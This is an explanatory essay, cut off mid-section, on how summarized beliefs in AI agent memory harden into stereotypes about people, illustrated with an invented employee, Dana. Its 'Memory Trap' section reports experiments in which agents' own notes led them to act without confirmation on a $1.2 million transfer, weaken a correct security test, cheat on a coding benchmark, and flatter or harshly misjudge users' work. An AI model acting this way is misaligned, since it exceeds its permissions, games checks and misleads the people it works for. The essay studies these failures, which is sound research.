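# How summarized beliefs in agent memory harden into stereotypes

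## What does an agent remember about a person, and when has a memory become a stereotype?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps or sessions, using tools and stored notes. People use agents as office assistants, coding partners and personal helpers, often the same one for months. In each session, the model reads a limited stretch of text (its context window) and produces an output. It keeps nothing for the next session, which is why Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) call such models "stateless" in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. Anything an agent appears to remember from an earlier session must be stored outside the model, as text or data that software supplies again later. This store is the agent's persistent memory.

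Months of email and chat do not fit in a context window, so agents summarize them. Several messages about late reports become "Dana struggles with deadlines", and from then on the agent reads that sentence instead of the messages. This summary is a derived belief, meaning a stored statement that the agent inferred and no one said outright. Many derived beliefs are accurate and save time. But some stop matching the events they were based on, persist despite evidence against them, and start to determine how the agent treats the person, much as stereotypes do among people.

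### The memory cycle

Take an invented office assistant that logs twelve reports by an employee, Dana. Nine arrive on time. Three arrive late, and all three fall in a single month when someone in Dana's family is ill. The assistant's memory handles them in a loop:

1. The software logs what happened. A report due on Monday came in on Wednesday. The record of one event as it happened is an episode.
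2. A model reads the episode, usually along with the messages around it, and writes a note.
3. Later, a model rewrites several notes into fewer, more general ones. This step is consolidation.
4. When a new task comes up, a retrieval step picks a handful of notes and puts them in the context window.
5. The agent acts with those notes in view. It might send Dana two extra reminders, or give the next urgent report to somebody else.
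6. The log records that action too, and the action becomes an episode.

In the last step, the assistant's many reminders to Dana enter the log, and a model that reads it later may take them as evidence about Dana when they are really evidence about the assistant. Lam and colleagues argue that mistakes persist and add up in a memory that the agent keeps rewriting, whereas a mistake in a fixed reference database spoils one lookup. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how often this happens.

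### Where written reflection came from

Having a model write down conclusions about people and then reason from them goes back to *Generative Agents* (2023). The researchers built a small simulated town with 25 characters, each run by the version of ChatGPT then available. Every character had a "memory stream", a timestamped list of observations in plain English. The stream included the character's own behaviour as well as other people's, so this early system already fed a character's actions back into its memory.

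The streams soon outgrew the context window. Summarizing everything gave bland results: a character named Isabella, asked what she was passionate about, talked about collaborations and a clean café. The researchers had the software choose records by a score instead:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the record, so after a week without retrieval it falls to about 43 percent of its starting value. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when it stores the record; it gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the record's text is in meaning to the current situation, using numerical representations of both. The software rescales each term to run from 0 to 1, and the researchers set all three weights to 1.

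None of the formula's terms measures whether a record is accurate or typical. Each retrieval resets a record's recency, so frequent retrieval alone can keep its recency score high. The importance score favours dramatic events, so a missed deadline would probably score higher than a met one. A formula like this could easily rank the three late reports in Dana's file above the nine punctual ones.

With retrieval alone, the characters generalized poorly. When Klaus, a student, was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he mostly passed in the corridor, because Wolfgang appeared most often in his records. The remedy was a reflection step, which ran whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, roughly two or three times a day. The model received the 100 latest records and proposed three high-level questions about them.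 The software retrieved records for each question, and the model wrote insights that cited those records by number. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification "(because of 1, 2, 8, 15)". With reflections in his memory, Klaus chose Maria, who was also absorbed in research.

Reflections went back into the same stream, where they were ranked for retrieval alongside plain observations and used to generate further reflections. The insight about Klaus, for example, drew partly on the statement that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification, which was itself an earlier reflection. Reflections built on one another in this way formed trees that grew more abstract toward the top. The software saved pointers from each reflection to its supporting records, but the retrieval score didn't use them. The researchers wanted a town full of vivid personalities and graded their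 characters on believability, so a reflection that exaggerated Klaus a little would have done no harm there.

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use the town's three-part score, and today's coding agents also manage their own memory, using memory files. Lam and colleagues describe a move from fixed schedules to systems that treat adding, updating, deleting and retrieving memories as choices. Developers train some of these systems by rewarding success on later tasks.

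### What current systems store

Memory products for developers tend to split the work into two steps. *Mem0* (2025) first extracts candidate facts from a conversation, then compares each with similar stored facts and chooses an operation to apply. The result of merging depends heavily on the instructions and inputs. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents remember their work with users, includes a consolidation prompt that tells the model to keep "still-valid conditions/exceptions" and to delete a note only for a listed reason, such as an explicit correction. These instructions suit Dana's case, but the prompt gives the model only the notes, without the dialogue. If the first note left out the illness, the model can't recover it when merging.

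Other designs keep a user profile. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) combines one with the full text of recent dialogue, running summaries and a long-term store. The profile starts as a form with empty categories, including name, age, preferences and personality traits, which a model fills in as conversations go on. An empty personality category keeps prompting the model to write something there.

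ChatGPT and Claude have both recently changed how they store memories, in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an older list of individual saved items and a newer, broader summary that ChatGPT continually updates. Claude used to write a synthesis of the user's chats every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it now saves separate topics during the chat. These include people in the user's work and life, so a manager's assistant can hold an entry on Dana even if Dana has never used it. By default Claude does not save sensitive matters such as health. The protection makes sense, but such a filter could leave a record of Dana's late reports without the family illness.

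Anthropic also sells consolidation to developers as a separate job. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a "dream", which reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, contradicted entries replaced by the latest value, and new insights added. The old store is unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists recurring mistakes and preferences shared across a team among the patterns that dreaming detects. Keeping the latest value is the right rule for a phone number but a doubtful one for a habit, because the latest few cases may be unusual.

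### What Dana did and what the agent concluded

Companies advertise these features as a way of being known. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, who wrote in 2025 that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". These two kinds of information enter a memory store differently. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe two hops. The first extracts facts the user stated, and they reserve the word memory for these. The second, inference, draws conclusions the user never stated.

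In their example, Alice asks ChatGPT to help with a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She has not described her role, her health or how she gets on with the manager, yet a model can make a plausible guess at all three. The email contains very little of that information, so the model draws on general knowledge of workplaces and of people who write such emails. A belief about one person may therefore consist largely of what is usual for people like her, even if nobody has mentioned a group.

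In Dana's case the same twelve reports could produce any of these notes:

| Note | What a later reader can no longer recover |
|---|---|
| "The report due 4 March arrived on 6 March. Someone in Dana's family was ill." | How the other eleven reports went |
| "Nine of Dana's twelve reports were on time. The three late ones all fell in March, during a family illness." | The exact dates |
| "Dana struggles with deadlines." | The count, the month and the illness |
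| "Dana is unreliable." | All of that, and the fact that the evidence concerned reports |

The note with the count is already a summary, but anyone can check it against the log. "Dana struggles with deadlines" is a trait belief, a derived belief that describes a person as generally being or doing something. Its scope, the situations in which the evidence supports applying it, is limited to months like March. Dana was late with a quarter of all reports, and only in March, so an agent that pads every deadline by a few days is overgeneralizing. "Dana is unreliable" is broader still, because it also covers keeping confidences and promises to clients, and the twelve reports are not evidence about either.

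The record does not prove that Dana is punctual either. Someone who misses one deadline in ten would still have about a 39 percent chance of delivering nine reports in a row on time. Twelve reports is a small sample, and "nine of twelve" lets a reader see that.

### Must a stereotype be false?

A workable definition of a stereotype in agent memory is a general belief about a person or group that the agent applies to new cases by default, without checking whether it fits. Under this definition, a stereotype can be true, though philosophers disagree about whether stereotypes must be false.

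Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalizations about groups that their holders largely shield from counterevidence. Blum includes falsity in the definition to keep a clear line between warranted and unwarranted generalizations. The term comes from printing, where it meant text cast in rigid form for repeated use, and Blum locates the rigidity in the way a person holds a generalization. Blum imagines being taught that Midwesterners are unfriendly, travelling there, finding the usual mix of people and dropping the belief. The belief was unwarranted and did Midwesterners a disservice, but it never worked as a stereotype. Another traveller might hold the same belief rigidly, failing to notice friendly Midwesterners or counting each as an exception.

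Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, thinks it does damage to require that a stereotype be false. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made it harder for American fathers than for American mothers to pass citizenship to children born abroad outside marriage. Justice Kennedy reasoned that mothers plainly have a better chance of bonding with the child, and concluded, "This is not a stereotype." Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that a stereotype can have empirical support and still be impermissible. Beeghly sides with O'Connor, because if stereotypes must be false, no accurate generalization can be criticized as one, whatever it does to the father who did raise his son. The psychologist Lee Jussim objects that the definition is inconsistent. *On the Pervasiveness and Logical Incoherence of Defining Stereotypes as Inaccurate* argues that social scientists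 cannot define beliefs about groups as inaccurate and then treat their own as accurate.

There is a more practical reason to leave falsity out, which is that it can be hard to tell whether a note like the one in Dana's file is false. Most stereotypes are generics, sentences without "all" or "most", such as "women are empathetic". Beeghly reports a theory by Ariel Cohen on which some generics are true when at least half the cases fit, and others when the trait is more common than elsewhere. Dana's reports are late 25 percent of the time, so "Dana's reports are late" is false by the first standard, but it is true by the second if Dana's colleagues are late 10 percent of the time. You can't tell from the note alone which standard applies, and "unreliable" is even vaguer. An outsider can, however, find out whether the agent looked at the record before acting on the note.

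A definition this broad has drawbacks. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, points out that on the similarly broad definition in Beeghly's later book, everyone has been stereotyped, which makes it harder to settle whose complaint should carry weight. Calling a belief a stereotype in this sense does not show that anybody did wrong. Blum and Beeghly also write about groups, so applying the word to a single person departs from their usage. Blum accepts that people do this in ordinary speech, but warns that the moral issues are not exactly the same. An unfair note about Dana, for example, lacks the history behind a racial stereotype.

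### Four marks of a hardened belief

Beliefs harden gradually, and an outsider can look for four signs. First, the belief is general, describing what Dana is like rather than what happened in March. Second, it is cut off from its evidence, so nobody can trace the note back to the reports. When ChatGPT's memory launched in 2024, OpenAI told users in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations"; the current version shows sources under some answers. Third, the agent uses the belief by default, so it shapes the next decision unless something intervenes. Fourth, the belief goes untested because the agent never compares it with new reports or does anything that could show it to be wrong.

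A single mark of a stereotype means little, because all useful knowledge is general and nobody rechecks everything. A note becomes worrying when the agent uses it by default without testing it, because then nothing in the agent's routine will ever make it check the note against the good reports.

The four marks are meant for derived beliefs, so the first step is to check whether anyone stated the belief. In OpenAI's launch post, a kindergarten teacher prefers 50-minute lessons with follow-up activities, and ChatGPT applies this whenever it helps with lesson plans. The belief is general, it operates by default, and probably no one tests it, but it isn't a stereotype because the teacher stated it and she is the authority on her own preferences. The verdict would change if a model inferred from the 50-minute lessons that she likes rigid structure, and then used that to plan her holidays.

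A true generalization stored with its evidence is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant stores "nine of twelve on time, the late ones all in March during a family illness", with links to the reports. This is fine as long as the assistant checks whether the current month resembles March and adds the thirteenth report to the count, but the links don't ensure that it does either. If reports thirteen to thirty all arrive on time and the assistant still relies on the old note and pads the deadlines, the note functions as a stereotype even though it is true and well documented.

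An accurate group average can also become a stereotype when applied to one person. Blum discusses the finding that Latino students had the highest school drop-out rate of any major ethnoracial group in the United States. Blum argues that a teacher may not treat a particular Latino student as likely to drop out, but might reasonably watch more closely for signs of trouble and step in earlier. Blum would not call the figure a stereotype, because it is valid. On the definition used here, it becomes one when the teacher acts on it without looking at the student. Frederick Schauer makes a serious opposing case, which Blum partly accepts, for rules based on averages, such as retiring pilots at 60 even though some older pilots fly as well as younger ones. That defence is strongest where checking each person is difficult or unreliable, which is seldom true for an office assistant. If Dana's department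 files 40 percent of its reports late, the figure is a fair guess about somebody who started this morning, but a poor one about Dana, whose twelve reports are already in the log.

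## How does one episode become a standing belief about a person?

Besides saving space, a trait belief such as "Dana struggles with deadlines" may help the agent predict what Dana will do in situations the log has never recorded. Zhao, Li and colleagues make this case in *PACIFIC* (2026) with the example of a friend who likes trying new things, feels drained at parties and avoids small talk. Because the friend once mentioned a rooftop mixer, software that matches topics would recommend a mixer for Saturday, but someone who had noticed the friend's introversion would suggest something new to do alone or with a few close friends.

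The test used 1,200 pairs of preferences and multiple-choice questions. Each pair reflected the high or low end of one of the Big Five traits, the most widely used set of personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). No preference in the model's history answered the question directly. Without any history, a model chose the right option 26 percent of the time, about chance with four options. A history of preferences reflecting various traits raised this only to 29 percent. When all the preferences concerned other topics but reflected the same trait as the question, accuracy reached 63 percent.

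This is a real advantage, but the test favours traits. The researchers generated every preference from a trait, so traits were bound to predict the answers fairly well. The 63 percent also depends on somebody having sorted the history by trait in advance. When software had to find the useful preferences without labels, accuracy was 30 percent with ordinary search and 43 percent with a search tool trained for the job. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real histories are mixed and unlabelled, so whether a trait is worth storing depends on how well an agent can identify it from such a history.

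### How many episodes does a trait need?

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), Harry, Ngong and colleagues tried to measure how much of what people reveal in writing is stable. Their dataset, Chameleon, contains 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user, each from a different forum. Software extracted features from every post, and GPT-4o used them to answer questionnaires on personality, values, motivation and risk as if it were the post's author. Averaged over 26 scales, 26 percent of the variance was between users and 74 percent was between posts by the same user. Someone might come across as anxious in a forum about suicide and ambitious in one about personal finance.

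The 74 percent includes a lot of measurement error as well as the effect of situations. The researchers extracted features in two ways, and the two scores for the same trait in the same post correlated at only 0.06 on average. They defend the scores by noting that the overall shapes of the profiles agreed much better, at 0.71, and that the scores moved as expected, with more neuroticism in the suicide forum, for example. But the shapes may agree partly because some scales probably run higher than others for nearly everyone.

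The 26 percent figure is doubtful too. Harry and colleagues call it a likely upper bound because, with three posts per user, chance alone makes users' averages differ. This effect could be large. Averages of three purely random scores have one third the variance of single scores, so an uncorrected calculation would give 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1), or 25 percent, even if users had no stable differences. The statistical model they name would normally correct for this, so it is unclear why they give the warning. It is safest to treat 26 percent as a generous estimate of how much a single short text reveals about a stable trait.

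Even a generous estimate shows why one episode is not enough. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, gives the reliability of an average of several observations:

reliability of k observations = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Here r is the reliability of one observation, the share of variance that reflects lasting differences between people. With r at 0.26, the results are:

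| Observations | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 / 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.78 / 1.52 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 2.60 / 3.34 | 0.78 |
| 26 | 6.76 / 7.50 | 0.90 |

After three observations, about half of the variation in people's averages would still come from circumstances and error. Nobody has measured r for office deadlines, and it could be higher or lower, but the pattern would be similar. The first few observations would help a lot, but it would still take many to be confident about a person.

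The formula also requires the temporary influences on each observation to be independent. Dana's three late reports don't meet this condition, because one family illness made all of them late. A common adjustment replaces the number of observations n with n / (1 + (n − 1) · c), where c is the correlation between those temporary influences. If c is 1, the three reports count as one. If c is 0.8 (an invented figure), they count as about 1.15, and the reliability is 0.29 instead of 0.51. If the nine punctual reports came from several months, their circumstances varied, so together they are better evidence about Dana's habits than the three late ones.

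Using the three late reports as a sample has a second problem. The formula describes an average over all the observations, but a model that writes its note after reading only the late reports has left out three quarters of the observations. An assistant needs only the episode to respond sensibly to a single missed deadline, for instance by asking Dana whether next week's report is on track. Some designs store such temporary states separately from traits.

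### How accurately do models infer personality?

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared models' judgements of people with an independent measure of what those people were like, which Chameleon lacked. The judgements were based on interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The independent measure was a short personality questionnaire that participants filled in during the same session. After data cleaning, 518 people had complete scores.

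The highest correlation between any model's rating and the matching questionnaire item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", which accounts for about 7 percent of the variance. Among the five broad traits, the highest was 0.25, for conscientiousness, the trait closest to what an office assistant might conclude about Dana. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reviews earlier studies of written text, which found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. In one of those studies, ChatGPT's confidence scores poorly predicted whether it was right.

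Yet when Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times on the same interviews, its trait ratings agreed closely across runs, and perfectly for conscientiousness. If an assistant that updates its memory over many sessions reads the same log on Monday and Friday and concludes both times that Dana is unreliable, it still has only one set of evidence. Counting how often a model reaches a conclusion can therefore make support seem to grow when no new report has come in.

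Several features of the study probably made the models look worse than they are. The questionnaire had only ten items, two per trait, and people's descriptions of themselves contain errors. The models date from early 2025, and today's may do better. Correlations were very low with 100 tokens of interview (a token is a word or part of one) and highest with 1,000, and the full transcript did not improve on that. Accuracy may be limited partly by how little a single conversation reveals.

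### People infer traits too

Like agents, people jump from an act to a trait. Psychologists call this spontaneous trait inference because people do it without being asked and often without noticing. In one common design, participants see photographs of people, each with a sentence about something the person did, such as stepping on a girlfriend's feet during a foxtrot. Later they see the photograph with the word "clumsy" and must decide whether that word appeared with it before. They wrongly say it did more often than they do for unrelated words.

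Bott, Brockmann and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous Trait Inferences From Behavior*, pooled 86 publications with 13,630 participants and found a moderate to large average effect, 0.59 on a standardized scale. The effect was stronger in tests of long-term memory than in tests immediately after each sentence. One interpretation is that people attach the trait to the person, and the trait then affects what they recall. Earlier work had suggested that people in Asian samples pay more attention to circumstances, so the researchers expected a weaker effect there, but they found no reliable difference.

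These experiments show that a trait comes to mind and becomes associated with a face. They don't show that people then treat the person accordingly, or that they would keep the belief if somebody explained the circumstances. Unlike the participants in these studies, an agent writes the inference down, so a later session may load "clumsy" without the foxtrot episode that prompted it.

### When "did" becomes "does"

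An episode can become a general belief largely through the wording of the note about it. Science summaries are a useful comparison because readers can check them against the original text, which includes the limits of its findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. One trial had found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A LLaMA model wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option". The summary left out the number of weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and it restated a past result as a fact in the present tense.

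The most frequent change was from a quantified claim to a generic one, like "Dana struggles with deadlines". The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in summaries by three of the models as in medical experts' summaries of the same articles. Instructing models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with a plain request for a summary. Claude models were an exception, as their summaries did not differ significantly in breadth from the original articles.

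Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, warn that generics can prompt overgeneralization, especially when different audiences interpret them differently. The same model may write an agent's memory in one session and read it in another, but it reads without the context it had when writing. A sentence meant as "was late several times" can easily be read later as "is usually late".

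Newer models still overstate, though they can often detect it when asked. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked current models whether anyone had already studied a research question. For questions that differed substantially from published work, the models described a cited paper as nearly answering the question in 138 cases where a separate check showed that it did not. When Zyskind asked the same models to check each paper on its own, they rejected 120 of those 138 claims and kept 230 of 245 similar claims that were correct. An agent could likewise check a belief about Dana against the twelve reports before saving it, but none of these studies tested this on notes about people.

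### The Memory Trap

A scientific summary is supposed to match its source, while a memory note is supposed to be useful later, and that adds pressure to generalize. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested what agents do with notes they have written themselves after an ordinary, harmless interaction. They start with a formal definition of scope. For a history H, a memory m and an agent π:

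- sc(H) is the set of situations in which the history justifies applying what the agent learned.
- sc(m) is the set of situations that the memory covers as written.
- sc_π(m) is the set of situations in which the agent in fact acts on the memory.

An agent can overgeneralize when it writes a memory or when it acts on one. When writing, it may produce a note that covers situations the history doesn't. For example, the assistant might write "Dana struggles with deadlines" and then add extra time to a deadline in October because of that note. When acting on a memory, the agent may apply it to a situation that neither the history nor the memory's wording covers. This happens if the assistant writes "late three times in March, during a family illness" and still adds time to the October deadline.

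One episode can become a standing belief when a summary drops a single condition. Suppose extra reminders suit Dana only in months like March, which make up one month in twelve. An agent that follows the full note exactly never sends a needless reminder, but if the shortened note omits that condition, following it exactly means sending needless reminders in the other eleven months, even though the note was right about March.

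#### From one chore to a standing rule

In the main experiment, users asked agents to do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the job and wrote a note about the user. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a much more serious task. An agent that looked at the details of this task would find a reason to check with the user first. In one case, the agent had to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account.

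The table gives the share of everyday-life tasks in which each Claude model acted without asking. For the transcript column, the researchers supplied the original conversation instead of the agent's note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

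A transcript leaves nothing out, so any unsafe action it causes is a read-time error by the definition above. For most of these models, the note did considerably more damage than the transcript. But Opus 4.8 did about as badly with the transcript as with the note, and when agents had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, transcripts often had as much effect as notes. Keeping the full record would therefore help in many cases but wouldn't eliminate the problem. Fable 5, the strongest of the five models, was affected least.

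Liang and colleagues also audited the notes. A model rated each instruction and the resulting note on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission that included irreversible actions affecting other people. Of 599 notes, 93.0 percent were broader than the instruction, by 2.05 levels on average. Two other judge models came within one level of the first model's rating on at least 94 percent of notes. That is a fairly loose standard on a five-level scale, but some disagreement between judges would not erase a shift of two levels. Depending on the model, between 69 and 94 percent of the notes stated a standing rule.

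These agents were Claude models, the same family whose science summaries had stayed close to their sources, but both the model versions and the task were different. The system prompt asked the agents to keep a note that would help the user in future sessions, and writing a rule is a natural way to do that. A developer who wants narrower notes could start by changing that instruction.

However, narrow wording alone did not make agents safe, and a note's rated scope did not consistently predict behaviour. Notes rated at or below the midpoint of the scale still led to unsafe actions in 79 percent of episodes, compared with 86 percent for the broadest notes. GPT-5.6, the one model from another company, stated a standing rule in only 15 percent of its notes, and these notes still raised its rate of unsafe actions. Wording does seem to matter somewhat. When Sonnet 4.6's memory file already contained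 a long, unrelated profile of the user, the model wrote fewer standing rules and its average rate of unsafe action fell from 80 to 53 percent. Someone who checks an agent's notes for sweeping statements will catch only some of the dangerous ones.

#### Kindness and rigour

Notes can also change how an agent judges a person's work, which is closer to Dana's situation. In one set of conversations, users described a painful event, such as losing a pet or a job, and asked for kindness instead of advice. In another, users were angry because soft feedback had let mistakes through, and they asked for rigour. The researchers then asked the agents to assess work by the same users.

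After the kindness conversations, all five Claude models were more likely to prefer the user's poem to a better one. Sonnet 5 did so in 84 percent of pairs, up from 53 percent. Four of the five also missed more errors in the user's mathematics, although these changes were smaller. Sonnet 4.6 missed 29 percent of errors, up from 22 percent. One of Opus 4.8's notes recorded a remark the user made on a bad evening, that they had stopped showing people their knitting after feeling "picked apart". Notes of this kind also affected how the model judged poetry. In a comparison where it had never chosen the user's poem without memory, it chose the poem in 26 of 40 trials with such notes.

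The requests for rigour had stronger effects in the other direction. Without memory, the models claimed to find flaws in at most 4 percent of sound arguments. With rigour notes, Sonnet 5 did so in 65 percent and Opus 4.7 in 61 percent. When the user's poem was the better one, Opus 4.7 chose it in 24 percent of pairs instead of 55 percent. The effects may have been stronger because about 92 percent of the rigour notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, compared with about 48 percent of the kindness notes.

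#### Repairs that hide faults

The same thing happened with procedures. Agents kept notes while repairing outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right thing to do. Later they encountered tests that were correct and had caught a real security fault. In 82 percent of episodes with its own notes from ten repair sessions, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault. The rate was 3 percent without memory and 1 percent with the full transcripts of those sessions, so almost all the harm here came from the notes.

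ImpossibleBench is a benchmark of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by violating the specification. With such notes, Opus 4.8's cheating rate on it rose from 29 to 74 percent, while Fable 5's rose only from 18 to 19 percent.

#### From permissions to Dana

These experiments show that a benign episode can become a harmful rule, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers scripted the conversations, deliberately chose later tasks outside the notes' scope, and loaded every note automatically, whereas a deployed agent would have to retrieve each note from among many others. Five of the six models tested come from Anthropic.

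The notes also recorded users' own preferences and working procedures, but none described a third party like Dana. Turning "don't ask me this time" into "never asks for confirmation" resembles turning "late in March" into "struggles with deadlines", and there is no obvious reason why models would summarize an absent colleague's behavior more carefully than the user's. Models may therefore make the same error about third parties, but this has not been tested.

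### What ChatGPT stored about its users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected memories that ChatGPT had saved about real people during ordinary use. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them. The histories of 65 users contained memories, 2,050 in all.

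ChatGPT saved 96 percent of the memories without any request that the researchers could detect. They searched users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". This search would have missed indirect requests. It might also have missed requests in other languages if the search terms were only in English, and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in another language. The true share is probably somewhat below 96 percent, but it would be much lower only if the search missed a great many requests.

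About 52 percent of the memories contained psychological information, meaning they referred to an emotion, desire, intention, belief or other mental state. Desires, which include simple preferences and goals, appeared in 73 percent of these memories, and most of the memories were far from judgements of character. One recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions, so it kept at least some detail about when the fear applied. GPT-4o labelled the memories and agreed with two human annotators on 93 percent of the judgements they checked.

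Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of memories were directly grounded in what users had said, but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also occur in the user's history, not the share of memories that were accurate. That history also included earlier memories, so a memory repeating an old inference could count as well grounded. When memories were compared only with the user's messages in the same conversation, the overlap was 63 percent.

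In a second, more informative measure, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess but only weakly supported. Some memories were rated too low because the supporting text was in an uploaded file that the judge did not see. On a sample of 50 ratings, the judge agreed with two of the researchers about 94 percent of the time.

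If these ratings are roughly right, most of the memories were faithful to the conversations, and a little under a quarter went beyond what users had stated. The audit in *The Memory Trap* found much more alarming results, but the two studies measured different things. Dash and colleagues checked whether a memory had support, while Liang and colleagues checked whether it was broader than its source. "Dana struggles with deadlines" would score well on word overlap if the log contained those words, and a lenient judge might call it a fair paraphrase of three late reports. Neither measure would penalize it for leaving out the illness.

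A simulation suggests that memory systems have the most trouble keeping details like the illness. In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 50 simulated users hidden preferences, skills and past experiences, let agents with five different memory systems help them with everyday tasks, and then tried to reconstruct the hidden facts from what the agents had stored. The systems largely captured stable preferences, but one-off experiences were much harder to recover because that required linking an event to the context and consequences that gave it meaning. An assistant is therefore more likely to keep the fact that Dana was late than the reason for it, even before anyone rewrites the note.

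## What happens to a summary that is rewritten many times?

Suppose the assistant starts with the careful note about Dana, which keeps the count, the month and the family illness. When April's reports arrive, a model uses them and the note to write a new version, and in May it works from the April version. With this repeated consolidation, any detail left out of one version is missing from the material for all later ones, so losses can accumulate beyond what a single summary would leave out. The growing gap between a summary and its evidence is summary drift, which Lam and colleagues call semantic drift.

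Developers already maintain descriptions of people in this way. In a prompt from *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (2026), a model receives an existing user profile and newly changed notes, and must write a revised profile of at most 2,000 characters. *EverMemOS* (2026) describes a profile with a field for "implicit traits", meaning preferences and habits, which the software updates from summaries instead of conversations. As precautions, the prompt instructs the model to omit anything without enough evidence, and EverMemOS tracks conflicts. But with a fixed length and a growing history, the model will have to shorten something in most rounds, and it can easily drop a qualifier such as "in March".

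### The odds for a qualifier

Suppose each rewrite has a 90 percent chance of keeping the phrase "during a family illness" (an invented figure for illustration). The phrase then has about a 12 percent chance of surviving twenty rewrites (0.9²⁰). An assistant that rewrites its notes every working day would reach twenty rewrites in four weeks. If it instead wrote a fresh summary from the twelve reports each time, the twentieth summary would still have a 90 percent chance of including the phrase.

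The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Chance of surviving one rewrite | After 5 rewrites | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that the phrase has the same chance of surviving each rewrite, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. A model that keeps the phrase once may well keep it again, which would make survival more likely than calculated. A tight length limit would make it less likely as material accumulates. The calculation also assumes that a lost phrase never comes back, which seems reasonable when the model sees only the shortened note. Notes therefore lose conditions more easily than they regain them, and become more general.

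### Nineteen puzzles

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of repeated rewriting. A model wrote lessons from solved tasks and kept revising the lessons as more solutions arrived. Many of the tests used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and writes a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles came from six families, with tasks such as changing only the largest object or keeping only the objects inside a frame. In the central tests the model received correct solutions, so errors in the solutions could not explain bad lessons.

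GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. After it wrote lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it solved 18 of the puzzles. When it instead read the solutions one at a time and revised its lessons after each, going through the set ten times, it solved only 10. The solutions and the instructions were the same in both conditions.

The difference remained over ten repetitions but was smaller. Average accuracy was 70.0 percent with one-pass lessons and 55.8 percent with streamed ones. The original fall from 100 percent probably overstates the damage, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had already solved, and it may have solved some of them by luck. A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer baseline, because GPT-5.4 solved each of them in at least half of ten runs without memory.

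| Condition | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After the first time through the set | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After the tenth time | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

A model with a 50 percent chance of solving a puzzle has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing it ten times in a row, so bad luck can't explain 11 unsolved puzzles. The average barely moved after the first round because the model solved the other 22 puzzles about 83 percent of the time on average, which brings the overall average to 55.1 percent. The lessons seem to have helped with the puzzles they fitted and made others nearly impossible. A trait belief about Dana could also help in some situations and hurt in others, and an average score wouldn't show it.

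### Do better agents avoid the decline?

Zhang and colleagues also gave a coding agent full control over its memory, including the freedom to inspect, revise and delete entries. They ran it with four recent models on 50 puzzles:

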